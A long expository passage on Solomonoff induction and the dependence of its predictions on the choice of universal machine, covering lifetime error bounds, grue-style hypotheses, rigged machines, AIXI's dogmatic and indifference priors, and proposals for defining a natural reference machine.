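The estimates so far allow a first version of the comparison Carlsmith asked for. A lifetime supplies about 10⁹ bits of data if we count only what a person remembers, and about 10¹⁷ if we use Carlsmith's placeholder. We compare this with K + c, where K is the complexity of the source and c is the compiler constant. Nobody knows this sum for the real world. Hutter's higher guess for the laws of physics was 160,000 bits, and the interpreters people have written take a few thousand, so we will assume a million bits for illustration.

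The learner's total expected excess log loss is then at most a million bits. At 10 bits a second, a person receives about 6 × 10⁹ bits in thirty waking years. If each bit is a separate yes-or-no prediction, the average excess loss is below 0.0002 bits. The bound on squared error also limits the typical gap between the learner's probability and the true one (the square root of the average squared gap):

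| Predictions in a lifetime | Average excess log loss, at most (bits) | Typical gap, at most (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 0.001 | 1.9 |
| 6 × 10⁹ | 0.00017 | 0.8 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0006 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0002 |

These limits leave a wide margin. Over 6 × 10⁹ predictions, the learner could be off by ten percentage points every time only if K + c were at least about 170 million bits.

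However, the calculation gives only an average loss per prediction. It doesn't show whether the data ever tested a particular belief, or when the errors occur. A million bits of loss could also come from 50,000 predictions in which the learner gave the actual outcome one chance in a million, since each would add about 20 bits. That is more than four such errors a day for thirty years, yet they would make up fewer than one in 100,000 of the learner's predictions.

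### Green and grue

Data count against a hypothesis only if a rival hypothesis predicts something different. In Neth's emerald example, suppose that on some machine the program for "green until date T, then blue" is 20 bits shorter than the program for "always green". The learner then starts with odds of 2²⁰ to one, about a million to one, in favour of the change to blue. Both hypotheses give every green emerald before T a probability of one, so each emerald adds zero bits of evidence. Even after ten billion emeralds, the odds are still about a million to one. When T arrives, the learner expects the next emerald to be blue with a probability of 99.9999 per cent.

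Twenty bits is a very small constant, about a fortieth of the length of Tromp's Brainfuck interpreter. A single green emerald after T would refute the rival and so overcome the constant, with the learner incurring 20 bits of log loss. But if T comes after the learner's death, the learner never sees that emerald. Its predictions about the emeralds it sees all come true, while its belief about emeralds after T stays wrong for its whole life.

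*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) gives a version of the puzzle in which emeralds turn blue after 2020. Green emeralds found since then have refuted that hypothesis, but they have not changed the odds between "always green" and "green until 2050, then blue", because both predict green for every emerald found so far.

The usual reply is that learners with different machines eventually agree. Neth derives this from a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. If two priors agree about which events have zero probability, then with probability one, their largest disagreement about any event shrinks to zero as shared evidence accumulates. This includes events in the distant future, such as the colour of every emerald that anyone will ever find. Solomonoff priors meet the condition because each dominates the others.

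The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it is compatible with the emerald case. Until T, a learner with a natural machine and a learner with the gruesome one could disagree almost completely about emeralds observed after T, then agree as soon as they saw one. Neth concludes that convergence gives no reason, after a finite number of green emeralds, to expect the next one to be green rather than grue. He cites Elga's *Bayesian humility* (2015) for the general point that long-run convergence does not remove short-run worries about subjectivity.

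Elga's main question is whether a rational person may be less than certain that her opinions will converge to the truth. Convergence theorems seem to force Bayesians to answer no. Elga replies that they can answer yes if they reject *countable additivity*, the rule that if infinitely many possibilities exclude one another, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities.

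Suppose there is one hypothesis for each year in which emeralds might change colour. Under countable additivity, the probabilities of these hypotheses add up to at most one, so the total for years after year t must shrink towards zero as t grows. A learner that gives "always green" any positive probability will therefore come to believe it if the emeralds stay green long enough. Without countable additivity, a learner could be sure that the colour will change in some year while giving each particular year a probability of zero, and no run of green emeralds would change its mind. The normalised Solomonoff prior is countably additive, so its learner can't have such beliefs. But the total for later years can stay large for much longer than a lifetime, so the short-run objection still applies.

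### How data confirm a general law

Whether a large amount of data supports a law depends on the law's rival hypotheses. Hutter compares two learners who see a series of black ravens. The first assumes that some fixed proportion of ravens is black and that every proportion from zero to one is equally likely. For this learner, the hypothesis that all ravens are black starts with probability zero, because it is one point in a continuous range, and stays at zero however many black ravens appear. The second learner gives half its prior probability to the proportion being exactly one and spreads the other half evenly over the range. After n black ravens, its probability that all later ones will be black is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 99.9 per cent after a thousand.

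The same thousand ravens therefore make one learner nearly certain and give the other no confirmation. Solomonoff's prior gives such laws a positive probability from the start, which Hutter considers a point in its favour.

The second learner makes fast progress because the alternatives it considers to "all ravens are black" predict that some ravens won't be black. If only 99 per cent of ravens were black, a run of a thousand black ravens would be very unlikely. Solomonoff's learner also considers alternatives that predict only black ravens until some distant time, and the thousand ravens are not evidence against those.

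*Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that if all ravens are black, the learner's belief in that law approaches certainty. But the remaining doubt shrinks more slowly than any computable function that falls to zero.

The reason is that some enormous numbers have short descriptions. For example, let n be ten to the power of ten to the power of a hundred. A program can run the true source until observation n and then print a white raven. If this program is 40 bits longer than the true source, its odds against the true source start at about one in a trillion and stay there until observation n. A lifetime of 10¹⁷ observations ends long before then, so it can't test the exception. On an ordinary machine this is harmless, since one in a trillion is a small doubt. But on a machine that makes the program with the exception 20 bits shorter than the true source,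 the learner would be almost certain all its life that a white raven will appear in the remote future.

Data can even lower the probability of a law that they fit. Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that gives half its weight to a world containing nothing black and no ravens, a quarter to a world of black ravens only, and nearly a quarter to a world with one black raven followed by non-black ones forever. A small remainder, say one per cent, goes to an ordinary Solomonoff prior. The law that all ravens are black starts with a probability of at least 75 per cent, because it holds in the first two worlds. Observing one black raven rules out the first world and lowers the law's probability to at most 53 per cent.

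This prior is artificial, but the effect is general. Leike and Hutter prove that on any computable sequence that obeys the law, the unnormalised learner's belief in the law falls infinitely often. If the learner is normalised, its belief in the law falls only finitely many times.

### When the errors can occur

The bounds on total error, Hutter writes, "give no guarantee on the next instance". For the next observation alone he proves a limit in the opposite direction, a minimum probability that the learner gives to being wrong. At time t, whatever the data have been, the learner gives the wrong next symbol a probability of at least about

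2^(−K(t)),

where K(t) is the length of the shortest program for the number t. (It is a different quantity from K, the complexity of the source.)

The proof builds a faulty copy of every program that fits the data by putting a prefix in front of it. The prefix runs the program until it has printed t − 1 symbols, then prints the wrong symbol and stops. It contains the number t, which takes K(t) bits, and some instructions of fixed length. The total weight of the faulty copies is therefore the total weight of the originals times 2^(−K(t)) and a constant that depends on the machine.

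This minimum is usually tiny. Numbers up to 6 × 10⁹ have programs of at most about 43 bits plus a constant, and for most t, 2^(−K(t)) is no more than 1/t. But some values of t have much shorter programs than their neighbours. A person who receives 10 bits a second would reach bit number 2³², about 4.3 billion, within their lifetime. If the program for 2³² took 15 bits, the learner would give an error at that moment a probability of about one in 33,000, ignoring the constant. That is about 130,000 times the upper limit of 1/t that holds for most times of that size.

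Hutter admits this looks odd. His example is a learner that fears doom on day 2²⁰ more than on an ordinary day. But he thinks it isn't absurd, since engineers expected software to fail on 1 January 2000, and the number of cells in an early embryo follows the powers of two. He adds that people rarely know their exact position in a sequence, such as how many ravens ornithologists have observed. Averaging over the possible positions would smooth out the peaks. That is a good reply for ravens, but Solomonoff's learner has its whole record and can count the bits it has received.

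The more serious difficulty is the lack of a useful maximum for the probability of error. For a computable sequence, Hutter shows that the probability the learner gives to the wrong symbol at step t is at most about 2 to the power of 2k − K(t), where k is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence so far and K(t) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number t. If every observation is a black raven, k is tiny, so the minimum and maximum nearly coincide and the learner quickly becomes confident. But K(t) is at most about 68 bits, apart from a constant, for any t up to 10¹⁷. Once k is larger than about 34 bits, the formula gives a maximum above one, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed one. For a source with even a few hundred bits of structure, the formula therefore doesn't limit the error in any single prediction within a lifetime.

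Tighter limits exist for independent draws from one fixed source, such as flips of the same coin. Hutter reports that the expected error at the nth observation, measured by squared Hellinger distance, is at most K ln 2 / n, up to a constant factor. For a coin with K = 300 bits, K ln 2 / n is about 0.02 after 10,000 flips. The learner can't postpone its errors, because the limit on the expected error falls with each observation. But Hutter doubts that sunrises are independent draws, and he notes that ornithologists don't sample ravens independently.

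### Does rescaling remove the problem?

The faulty programs in Hutter's proof stop after printing the wrong symbol. Such programs are also the reason for rescaling, or normalising, the learner's probabilities, so normalisation might remove the minimum. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* conjectures that a similar minimum still holds after normalisation.

*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) defines the usual kind of normalisation, and the answer follows from that definition. The unnormalised learner divides the weight of each continuation by M(x), the weight of every program that fits the data x. The normalised learner divides by M(x0) + M(x1), which leaves out programs that print nothing further. This second divisor is never larger than the first, so normalisation never lowers the probability of the wrong symbol, and the minimum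 on that probability still holds. The maximum also still holds on computable sequences. Leike and Hutter show that the total weight of programs that print a wrong symbol at time t is 2^(−K(t)) to within a constant factor, while the weight of the correct programs never falls below a fixed level.

Normalisation does make a difference for one problem. Lattimore and colleagues consider a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it, while the other bits can be anything, including a series that no computer could generate. They remark that any child would soon learn to predict the repeats.

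The bound on total loss doesn't show that Solomonoff's learner will learn to predict the repeats, because it only limits the sum of the losses over all the bits. Suppose a simple predictor gives even odds on the free bits and is certain of the repeats. By dominance, the learner's total log loss is at most a constant more than this predictor's. But if the learner does better than even odds on the free bits, it could lose as much on the repeats as it saved on the free bits and still satisfy the bound. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised learner's probability for the correct repeat still approaches one, and that the unnormalised learner's can fail to. Their theorem concerns the limit, so it doesn't establish how many repeats the learner needs to see.

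### From algebra to linguistics

A learner can also answer questions in one subject successfully for a long time and learn almost nothing about another, as in Solomonoff's example of the switch from algebra to linguistics. Suppose that the shortest program for answering the algebra questions is 10,000 bits long, and that a program for both subjects is 60,000 bits long. The learner's total excess log loss across both subjects is then at most about 60,000 bits. It might answer a billion algebra questions and incur only 10,000 bits of that loss. The bound would still allow 50,000 bits of loss on linguistics, enough for the learner to do no better than a coin toss on 50,000 yes-or-no questions.

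Hutter's bound on future error, which accounts for what the learner has already seen, leads to the same conclusion. Once the learner has mastered algebra, more algebra questions do not shorten the description of linguistics.

Some of what the learner gains in algebra can carry over to linguistics, though. Programs that begin with an interpreter for a better machine, V, start with about 2^(−c) of the weight, where c is the compiler constant. If together they predict the algebra answers better than all the other programs by more than c bits, they will hold most of the weight. The learner then approaches linguistics almost as if it had started with V, and doesn't have to overcome the constant again. With a constant of 5,000 bits and an advantage of 0.01 bits per observation, overcoming it would take half a million observations.

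This is probably the best reason to expect a lifetime of ordinary data to help with new questions. But it applies only if V did better than the learner's own machine on the old ones. If the learner's machine is as good as V at algebra but bad at linguistics, the algebra answers give V no advantage, and the learner begins linguistics with all its original biases. The gruesome machine is the extreme case, because it can match a natural machine on every subject until T.

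### Are good predictions most of the time enough?

Defenders can reply that most predictions will still be good. The figures at the start of this section support this, and Hutter points out that the learner's doubts about a simple sequence can't be large too often, since their sum is finite. Most of what a person predicts also involves familiar things, like the rooms and faces they see every day.

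Hutter concedes that predictions from sequences shorter than typical compiler lengths can be arbitrary. His remedy is to put all our scientific knowledge in front of the new data, so that the learner predicts from a long string. This helps whenever the scientific record has already tested the rival answers to a question. It doesn't help predict the color of emeralds after T, because both hypotheses fit the whole record. The length of the string therefore matters less than whether the rival hypotheses make different predictions about some of the data in it.

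Averages are also a poor guide to rare situations. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* shows this for a learner that only approximates the ideal mixture of hypotheses. Suppose the mixture gives some opening series of observations a probability of one in a billion. The approximate learner copies the mixture everywhere else, but after that opening it gives even odds on each of the next ten million bits. Its expected loss rises by at most 0.01 bits in total, because the opening is so rare. But if the world does begin that way and the following bits are fixed, the learner makes ten million useless predictions in a row.

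In general, the extra error in a particular world can be as large as the average shortfall divided by that world's prior weight, or about 2^K times the shortfall for a source of K bits. The extra error averaged over all worlds, weighted by their priors, stays about as small as the shortfall itself. An exact Solomonoff learner can't fail on this scale in a simple world, because its total loss is at most K bits. But its good average performance is likewise weak evidence about situations that contribute almost nothing to the average.

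For a rare question, what matters is how many observations bear on it and how much evidence each one gives. One of the tasks that Solomonoff mentions is judging from a description whether a mushroom is edible or poisonous. Suppose that a certain mushroom makes 90 per cent of the people who eat it ill, and that the learner's machine gives the hypothesis that it is harmless a 20-bit advantage. If one meal in a hundred makes people ill anyway, an illness gives 6.5 bits of evidence for poison and a healthy diner takes away 3.3. The average is about 5.5 bits a meal. Here are some totals over thirty years, with the same 20-bit disadvantage to overcome in each case:

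| What the learner observes | Average evidence each time (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A 60 per cent coin, flipped once a day | 0.029 | 318 |
| A 60 per cent coin, flipped once a year | 0.029 | 0.9 |
| Four meals of the mushroom | 5.5 | 22 |
| A green emerald every day, all before T | 0 | 0 |

The daily coin overcomes the disadvantage in about two years, while the yearly coin would need nearly seven centuries. On average, four meals are enough to identify the poison, although they make up a negligible part of the 6 × 10⁹ bits the learner receives. The other bits leave the odds at a million to one in favour of eating the mushroom until someone has eaten it, or something similar enough to distinguish the two hypotheses.

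## Can a badly chosen machine keep a learner wrong for a lifetime?

With the biased machines in the last section, the learner was wrong about a few untested questions, but most of its everyday predictions were good. It is easy to build a universal machine that spoils every prediction a learner makes in its lifetime.

### A machine with a long header

Given an ordinary universal machine V and a large number N, we can build a new machine H that starts by reading a header of up to N bits from its input. If H reads a 1, it stops reading the header and copies the rest of the input to the output. If all N bits are zeros, it runs V on the rest of the input.

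H is universal and resembles the earlier machine that ran ordinary programs only after a billion ones in a row. The shortest prefix that turns H into V is N zeros, so c(H to V) is N. Even if N is 10¹⁷, writing it in binary takes only 57 bits, so c(V to H) is probably no more than a few hundred bits.

Now feed H with coin tosses. The chance that the first N tosses are all zeros is 2^(−N), so H almost always ends up copying. A copier fed with coin tosses prints any particular string of n bits with probability 2^(−n). For a string x of n bits, the prior is therefore

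M_H(x) = (1 − 2^(−N)) × 2^(−n) + 2^(−N) × M_V(x).

The learner starts out almost certain that its observations are fair coin flips, and leaves a weight of 2^(−N) for everything that a learner on V would consider. That tiny weight makes the prior universal. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) shows that a pure copying machine can print every string but doesn't have the dominance property. As n grows, the probability it gives to a run of n zeros falls below any fixed fraction of the probability given by a machine that prints only zeros.

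Suppose that the learner on H sees nothing but zeros, and that the program for endless zeros is K bits long on V. On H the same program needs N + K bits. Each zero halves the weight of the coin-flip hypothesis and leaves the weight of the program unchanged, so the two weights are equal after about N + K zeros. With N = 20 and K = 10, and counting only these two hypotheses, the learner's beliefs change like this:

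| Zeros seen | Probability of the endless-zeros program | Probability that the next bit is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about one in a million | 50.0% |
| 25 | 3.0% | 51.5% |
| 30 | 50% | 75% |
| 35 | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| 40 | 99.9% | 99.95% |

The learner's predictions barely change over the first 25 observations, then reverse within about ten more. On a version of V with a four-bit copying program, the two hypotheses would be equally probable after only six zeros.

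If N is 10¹⁷, the learner needs more than 10¹⁷ zeros, which exceeds every lifetime total in the earlier table except the raw capacity of the cones. A learner using H would therefore still believe at the end of its life that a perfectly regular world was the result of chance. If N were 10¹⁹, the number of zeros needed would exceed the capacity of the cones as well, and writing N would take only seven more bits.

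No other data would correct the learner sooner, because each bit of data gives at most one bit of evidence against a fair coin. Less regular data give much less evidence per bit, so the learner would need about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ flips of the 60 per cent coin to detect its bias.

This is consistent with the error bounds, which allow the learner on H a total log loss of up to N + K bits. The learner loses one bit per observation throughout its life.

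The coin-flip hypothesis favours neither bit, so the same bit always seems more likely on both machines, although on H the margin is immeasurably small. A learner who only had to name the next bit would therefore do equally well on H or V. But on H, even after a quadrillion zeros, the learner would lack the confidence to accept a bet at slightly worse than even odds that the next bit will be zero.

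A small change makes the guesses wrong too. If the copier reads two bits of input for every bit it prints, and prints a 0 only if both are 0, the learner assigns a probability of about 75 per cent to a 1 after every zero. Each zero now counts for two bits of evidence, which halves the time before the learner recovers. Doubling N restores the delay and adds only one bit to the counter.

The same method works for beliefs about things other than coin flips. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that multiplying a universal prior by any fraction between 0 and 1 and giving the remaining weight to any single computable hypothesis produces another universal prior. Young reports a proof by Wood and colleagues that every such mixture is the prior of some universal machine. So one can build in any computable hypothesis, with any degree of confidence short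 of certainty, by choosing the right machine.

### Any prediction after any record

Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for a short record x and any finite continuation y, someone can choose a universal machine on which the learner predicts y after x. They don't spell out the construction, but the earlier machine with a long string built in shows how to do it. Let R be a machine of that kind, which prints x and then y if the first bit of its input is 0, and runs V on the rest if the first bit is 1. Half of all coin-toss inputs then produce x followed by y, so after seeing x the learner gives y a probability of at least

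1 / (1 + M_V(x)).

If M_V(x) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the learner's doubt about y is at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A longer or more complicated record makes M_V(x) smaller and the learner more confident in y.

The argument doesn't depend on the length of x, so it holds even for a record of 10¹⁷ bits. The machine's influence fades as the record grows only if someone chooses the machine first, and a person's record stops growing at death.

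A learner on R never falls more than one bit of total log loss behind a learner on V, but it can still make a confident false prediction. Suppose the learner on V loses 10,000 bits while predicting the record x. The learner on R loses at most one bit over the same record, because x is built into its machine. If y then fails to appear, the learner on R loses about 10,000 bits at once, which cancels its earlier advantage.

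However, building R requires knowing the whole record, so nobody could choose R before the learner's life began except by extraordinary luck.

Another machine, G, can be designed without knowing the record in advance. G treats the first ten bits of its input as a header. If the header contains a 1, G runs V on the rest of the input until t bits of output have appeared, and then prints y. If the header is all zeros, G runs V on the rest of the input without interruption. A learner on G predicts the first t bits exactly as a learner on V would, and then gives y a probability of at least 99.9 per cent, whatever the record was. This is a general version of the "gruesome" machine that Neth describes. G can imitate V with a compiler of ten bits, and if t and y are simple, V can imitate G with a compiler of a few hundred bits. Short compilers in both directions therefore don't rule out an absurd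 prediction at a chosen moment.

A learner on G recovers once y fails to appear, because that rules out every program with a 1 in its header. From then on it predicts as it would on V, having lost at most ten extra bits. A learner on H with N = 10¹⁷ gets no such correction within its lifetime.

### When the learner chooses what to observe

So far, the learner's beliefs have not affected what it observes. People, however, choose what to look at, whom to ask and what to eat, so their beliefs affect what evidence they get. AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter introduced in 2000, extends Solomonoff induction to this situation. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It chooses actions to maximise its expected total reward under a universal prior over computable environments, usually giving less weight to rewards in the distant future.

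Leike and Hutter construct a *dogmatic prior* for this agent. They start with any computable policy, a rule that specifies an action for every possible history. They define an environment that behaves as an ordinary universal prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent first deviates. They call this outcome hell. The dogmatic prior gives most of its weight to this environment and a small share, ε, to the ordinary prior.

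Suppose an agent can pull either of two levers. The left one pays 0.3 each time, the right one pays 0.9, and the policy is always to pull the left one. Let ε be 0.001. By experience the agent learns that the left lever pays 0.3. If it pulled the right lever, it would expect an average reward of at most

0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001.

So it pulls the left lever, and it will go on doing so as long as it expects more than 0.001 from that lever.

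While the agent obeys the policy, the punishing environment and the ordinary prior make the same predictions about everything it sees, so its observations can't change the odds between them. Watching someone else pull the right lever wouldn't help, because only the agent's own departure from the policy brings punishment. The agent could refute the punishing environment by pulling that lever once, but it never does.

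*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike's thesis, gives a compiler constant of −log₂ ε bits, rounded up, for a dogmatic machine to imitate the ordinary one. For ε = 0.001, that is ten bits. A constant of that size would add at most ten bits to a passive learner's log loss over its whole life. Misleading a passive learner about everything for a lifetime would take a constant as large as the lifetime's data. But ten bits can be enough to keep an agent wrong forever if it chooses its own evidence.

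*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, simulates this failure. The agent is placed on a grid and starts out believing that the neighbouring squares are very probably traps. There are no traps, but the agent never overcomes this belief and performs almost as badly as possible.

Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* works more like the long header on H. For an agent that lives for m steps and has two possible actions at each one, the machine reads a header of m bits and swaps the two actions at every step where the header has a 1. When coin tosses supply the header, each action is as likely to have the other's effect as its own. An agent could press one button a thousand times and get food, press the other a thousand times and get none, and still have no preference for its next press, because each step has its own random bit and the earlier bits carry no information about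 the next one. Leike and Hutter prove that under this prior every policy is equally good for the agent's whole life.

The constructions compare as follows, assuming that any numbers, continuations and policies built into a machine are simple:

| Machine | Bits it needs to imitate V | Bits V needs to imitate it | Effect on the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, with N = 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ | a few hundred | treats a lifetime of data as coin flips |
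| R | 1 | about the complexity of x and y | expects y after record x |
| G | 10 | a few hundred | expects y at time t |
| Indifference prior, m steps | m | a few hundred | sees no difference between its actions |
| Dogmatic prior, ε = 0.001 | 10 | a few hundred | never departs from its policy |

The figures of a few hundred bits are rough estimates, since nobody seems to have written these interpreters out.

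### Why the limit theorems help only one kind of learner

Leike's thesis states that, for passive prediction, the compiler constant can be so large that no finite-time guarantee holds independently of the machine, but that Solomonoff induction still succeeds in the limit "even for terrible choices" of machine. The learner on H will therefore recover if it lives long enough to see its 10¹⁷ zeros. Success in the limit has probability one when the data come from a computable source, but it isn't guaranteed on every individual sequence. Sterkenburg notes that for any two Solomonoff-style predictors, there are some sequences on which their predictions never converge.

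Even an infinite lifetime may not correct an agent's false beliefs. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no invariance theorem. The agent is still guaranteed to learn to predict the rewards of the policy it actually follows. The agent with the levers has correct beliefs about the left lever and everything else it sees. It is wrong only about what would happen if it pulled the other lever, but that false belief determines every choice it makes.

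The failure can occur even in a pure prediction task. Suppose AIXI earns one point for each bit it guesses correctly, and the policy guesses only every third bit correctly. Leike and Hutter point out that a dogmatic prior for that policy makes AIXI do worse than random guessing. They add that an agent that cares only about its next reward succeeds. At some steps it will expect the policy's guess to be wrong, so it has nothing to lose by guessing differently. When a different guess earns a point, that refutes the threat of hell.

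An obvious remedy is to make the agent explore. In *Thompson sampling*, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Leike's thesis proves that this agent acts optimally in the limit. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also mentions Thompson sampling as a way to ease the problem of dogmatic priors.

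Within a lifetime, Thompson sampling doesn't remove the dependence on the machine. With ε = 0.001, about one pick in a thousand comes from the ordinary prior, so the agent should try the right lever after some thousands of picks. But the wait grows exponentially with the constant, and for a constant of c bits it is about 2^c picks. At one pick a second, thirty waking years allow just under 2³⁰ picks, so an agent with a constant of 40 bits would need more than a thousand lifetimes on average before it first acted on the ordinary prior. The real wait would be longer, because the agent has to stay with each pick for a while.

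Exploration is also dangerous in worlds where some mistakes are permanent. Leike's thesis describes two worlds with two actions each. In one world the first action leads to full reward for ever and the second to none, and in the other world the effects are reversed. Whatever an agent does first, it loses all future reward in one of the two. An agent that explores enough to succeed in the limit will also find every trap, so the dogmatic agent's caution isn't necessarily irrational. If the punishing environment were real, always pulling the left lever would be the best policy, and the agent's observations would be exactly the same.

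Some restricted problems avoid the difficulty. Leike and Hutter mention a class of environments in which the agent can always get back to where it was. An agent that considers only these environments, and looks far enough ahead, learns to act optimally whatever weights it gives them. Solomonoff's approach rules out that restriction because it covers every computable environment, including those with traps.

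### Would anyone choose such a machine?

Defenders can reply that nobody would use these machines, because H contains a pointless header of 10¹⁷ bits and the dogmatic machine is built to protect one particular policy. Leike and Hutter say that the machines behind their two priors "should be considered unnatural", and they hope the examples will help researchers find natural ones.

For passive learners the reply is strong, because only very large constants delay learning for long. Suppose a person receives ten bits a second of perfectly regular data. A header of a hundred million bits would delay learning by about six months of waking life. A header of 5,200 bits, the length of the C interpreter for binary lambda calculus, would delay it by about nine minutes. Noisier data would lengthen both delays, but a defender still needs to exclude only machines with enormous constants, and no interpreter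 people have written has a constant near that size.

But the reply gives up the claim that the choice of machine doesn't matter. The convergence theorems apply equally to H and V, so the defender has to exclude H by judging, before seeing any evidence, that it is a bad place to start. This puts the defender in the same position as any other Bayesian who says that reasonable people don't start with absurd priors.

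The learner's own evidence cannot replace that judgement either. A learner on H sees the same orderly world as everyone else and correctly calculates from its own prior that the order is probably a coincidence. The ordinary machine V looks strange when measured from H, because H needs 10¹⁷ bits to imitate V and none to imitate itself.

Judgments of how well an agent acts also depend on the choice of prior. Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter show that an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum under a suitable prior. They also show that AIXI, which gets the highest possible score under the prior it is built on, can score close to the minimum under another.

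The reply is also weaker for agents because even a small constant can cause harm. Excluding every machine with a constant above a million bits, or even above a hundred, would still allow the dogmatic machine, which needs only ten. One would have to exclude that machine because of what it makes the agent believe. Even choosing a natural machine would not fully solve the problem. Leike's thesis shows that an agent that maximises expected reward under any prior that gives every computable environment some weight explores too little, so in some environments it never learns to act optimally.

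## Can the choice of machine be justified or made harmless?

Anyone who wants to exclude the rigged machines of the last section has to do so before seeing any evidence. In *Solomonoff Induction: A Solution to the Problem of the Priors?*, Aron Vallinder (2012) calls the underlying problem language dependence and distinguishes three responses. One can deny that the prior depends on the machine, admit that it does but argue that some machines are better than others, or accept that no machine is better than any other.

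Vallinder rejects the claim that the choice of machine doesn't matter, because the prior plainly changes with the machine. McQueen and Müller come closest to making that claim. In their account of algorithmic idealism, only results that hold on every universal machine count as predictions of the theory. One such result is that, as an unbroken run of ones grows, the probability of another one approaches certainty. But this rule leaves no predictions about the next observation after a finite record, because the probabilities depend on which machine is used.

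Vallinder himself thinks defenders should argue that some machines are better than others. Several have tried.

### Natural machines

Rathmanner and Hutter make a "soft assumption" that the learner's machine is natural, meaning that it has no extreme biases and doesn't make intuitively complex strings look simple. They admit that every string, however complex, has a one-bit program on some universal machine. They regard this as a "philosophical nuisance" that arises only on machines designed for the purpose, and suggest the basic instruction set of an ordinary processor as a fairly unbiased choice.

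The term "natural" has no rigorous definition. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* lists finding one as the most important open problem about universal induction and probably the hardest. It also suggests the more modest goal of writing down several desirable properties and proving that at least one machine has them all.

The existing formal standards are too weak to justify a choice of machine. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) compares two of them. Kolmogorov's standard requires only that a machine's shortest programs never be longer than those of any other machine by more than a constant. Solomonoff's also requires that the machine be able to imitate any other machine by adding a fixed prefix to that machine's programs. A machine that accepts only programs of even length can meet Kolmogorov's standard, because padding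 adds only a bit or two, but it fails Solomonoff's, because no fixed prefix lets it imitate a machine that accepts programs of every length. Solomonoff's standard is therefore stricter, but every rigged machine in the last section meets it.

Rathmanner and Hutter also propose counting a machine as natural if some agreed reference machine has a short interpreter for it. This test measures how easily the reference machine can imitate the candidate, but it matters more to the learner how easily the candidate can imitate the reference machine. H, the machine with the long header, therefore passes, while the machine with a long string built in fails, although it adds at most one bit to its user's log loss.

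Carlsmith considers a requirement that works in the more useful direction. The chosen machine only has to be able to imitate some natural machine with a prefix that isn't ridiculously long. Rathmanner and Hutter's *short compiler assumption* covers both directions, because it holds that any two natural machines can interpret each other with short programs. The three requirements sort the rigged machines differently:

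| Requirement | H (10¹⁷-bit header) | Machine with a long string built in | G (expects y at time t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference machine can imitate it briefly | passes | fails | passes |
| It can imitate the reference machine briefly | fails | passes | passes |
| Both | fails | fails | passes |

Suppose a machine imitates the reference machine "briefly" if it needs at most 10,000 bits to do so, which is enough for every interpreter in the earlier table. If the data are perfectly regular and arrive at ten bits a second, such a machine delays its user by only about 17 minutes. This restriction makes the choice of machine harmless for average predictions over a lifetime.

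The limit does nothing for untested questions, because G easily meets it. A stricter limit wouldn't help much either. One low enough to exclude G, perhaps a few hundred bits, would also mean that binary lambda calculus and an ordinary PC can't both be natural, unless someone finds an interpreter much shorter than the 3,064-bit one.

### Is "natural" circular?

All of these tests need a reference machine. Rathmanner and Hutter say it seems reasonable to use the most natural machine, but that this is "obviously a circular endeavor". Carlsmith describes the same difficulty as a regress. If a machine counts as simple when a second machine can imitate it with a short program, we need to know whether the second machine is simple, and so on.

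Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the exact choice isn't critical. If short interpreters connect all the intuitively natural machines, having a fixed reference point matters more than having the best one. That is a good answer for someone choosing between C and Lisp, but it doesn't help someone who doubts that human intuitions about simplicity are a good guide to the world.

Some defenders think simplicity is objective, so that sufficiently intelligent beings anywhere would agree about it. Carlsmith calls this *simplicity realism*. He worries that it mistakes a fact about how human brains process information for something deeper, and he asks people who rely on it to say so openly. Simplicity realism would end the regress if true, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what objective simplicity is. Solomonoff's theory can't supply one, because it was supposed to explain simplicity in terms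 of machines.

Sterkenburg makes a related objection. The theory's central guarantee is that the learner will eventually predict any computable source well. This holds equally on every universal machine, so an argument for one machine has to come from outside the theory. He thinks these arguments "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases", meaning assumptions that help a learner in some worlds and hinder it in others.

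Even if everyone agreed on a machine, they would still have to choose the random source that supplies its input. A program's weight depends only on its length because that source is a fair coin. Sterkenburg points out that the fair coin could be replaced with any computable random source that gives no single endless sequence a positive probability, and the class of available priors would stay the same. If the coin produced a 1 sixty per cent of the time, a program of ten ones would have about 58 times the weight of a program of ten zeros. The fair coin has the intuitive advantage of treating all inputs alike. But the proofs of good prediction rely on dominance, which the other priors also have, so Sterkenburg doubts that Occam's razor contributes anything to those proofs.

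### Ranking machines by how others imitate them

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Markus Müller tries to avoid the regress by comparing machines only with one another. He compares an ordinary machine, U_nice, with a rigged one, U_bad, which has a million-bit string built in, like the earlier machine. U_bad can imitate U_nice with a single bit, while U_nice needs about a million bits to imitate U_bad. Müller's idea is that unnatural machines are generally hard for other machines to imitate.

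He turns this idea into a measure using a random walk. Once a machine has read one bit of input, it responds to the remaining input as some other machine would respond to a fresh input. The walk therefore starts at any universal machine, feeds it random bits, and records which machine it matches after each one. It skips any bit that would make the machine non-universal. If the walk eventually spends a stable share of its time at each machine, those shares can serve as probabilities for the machines, and no reference machine is needed.

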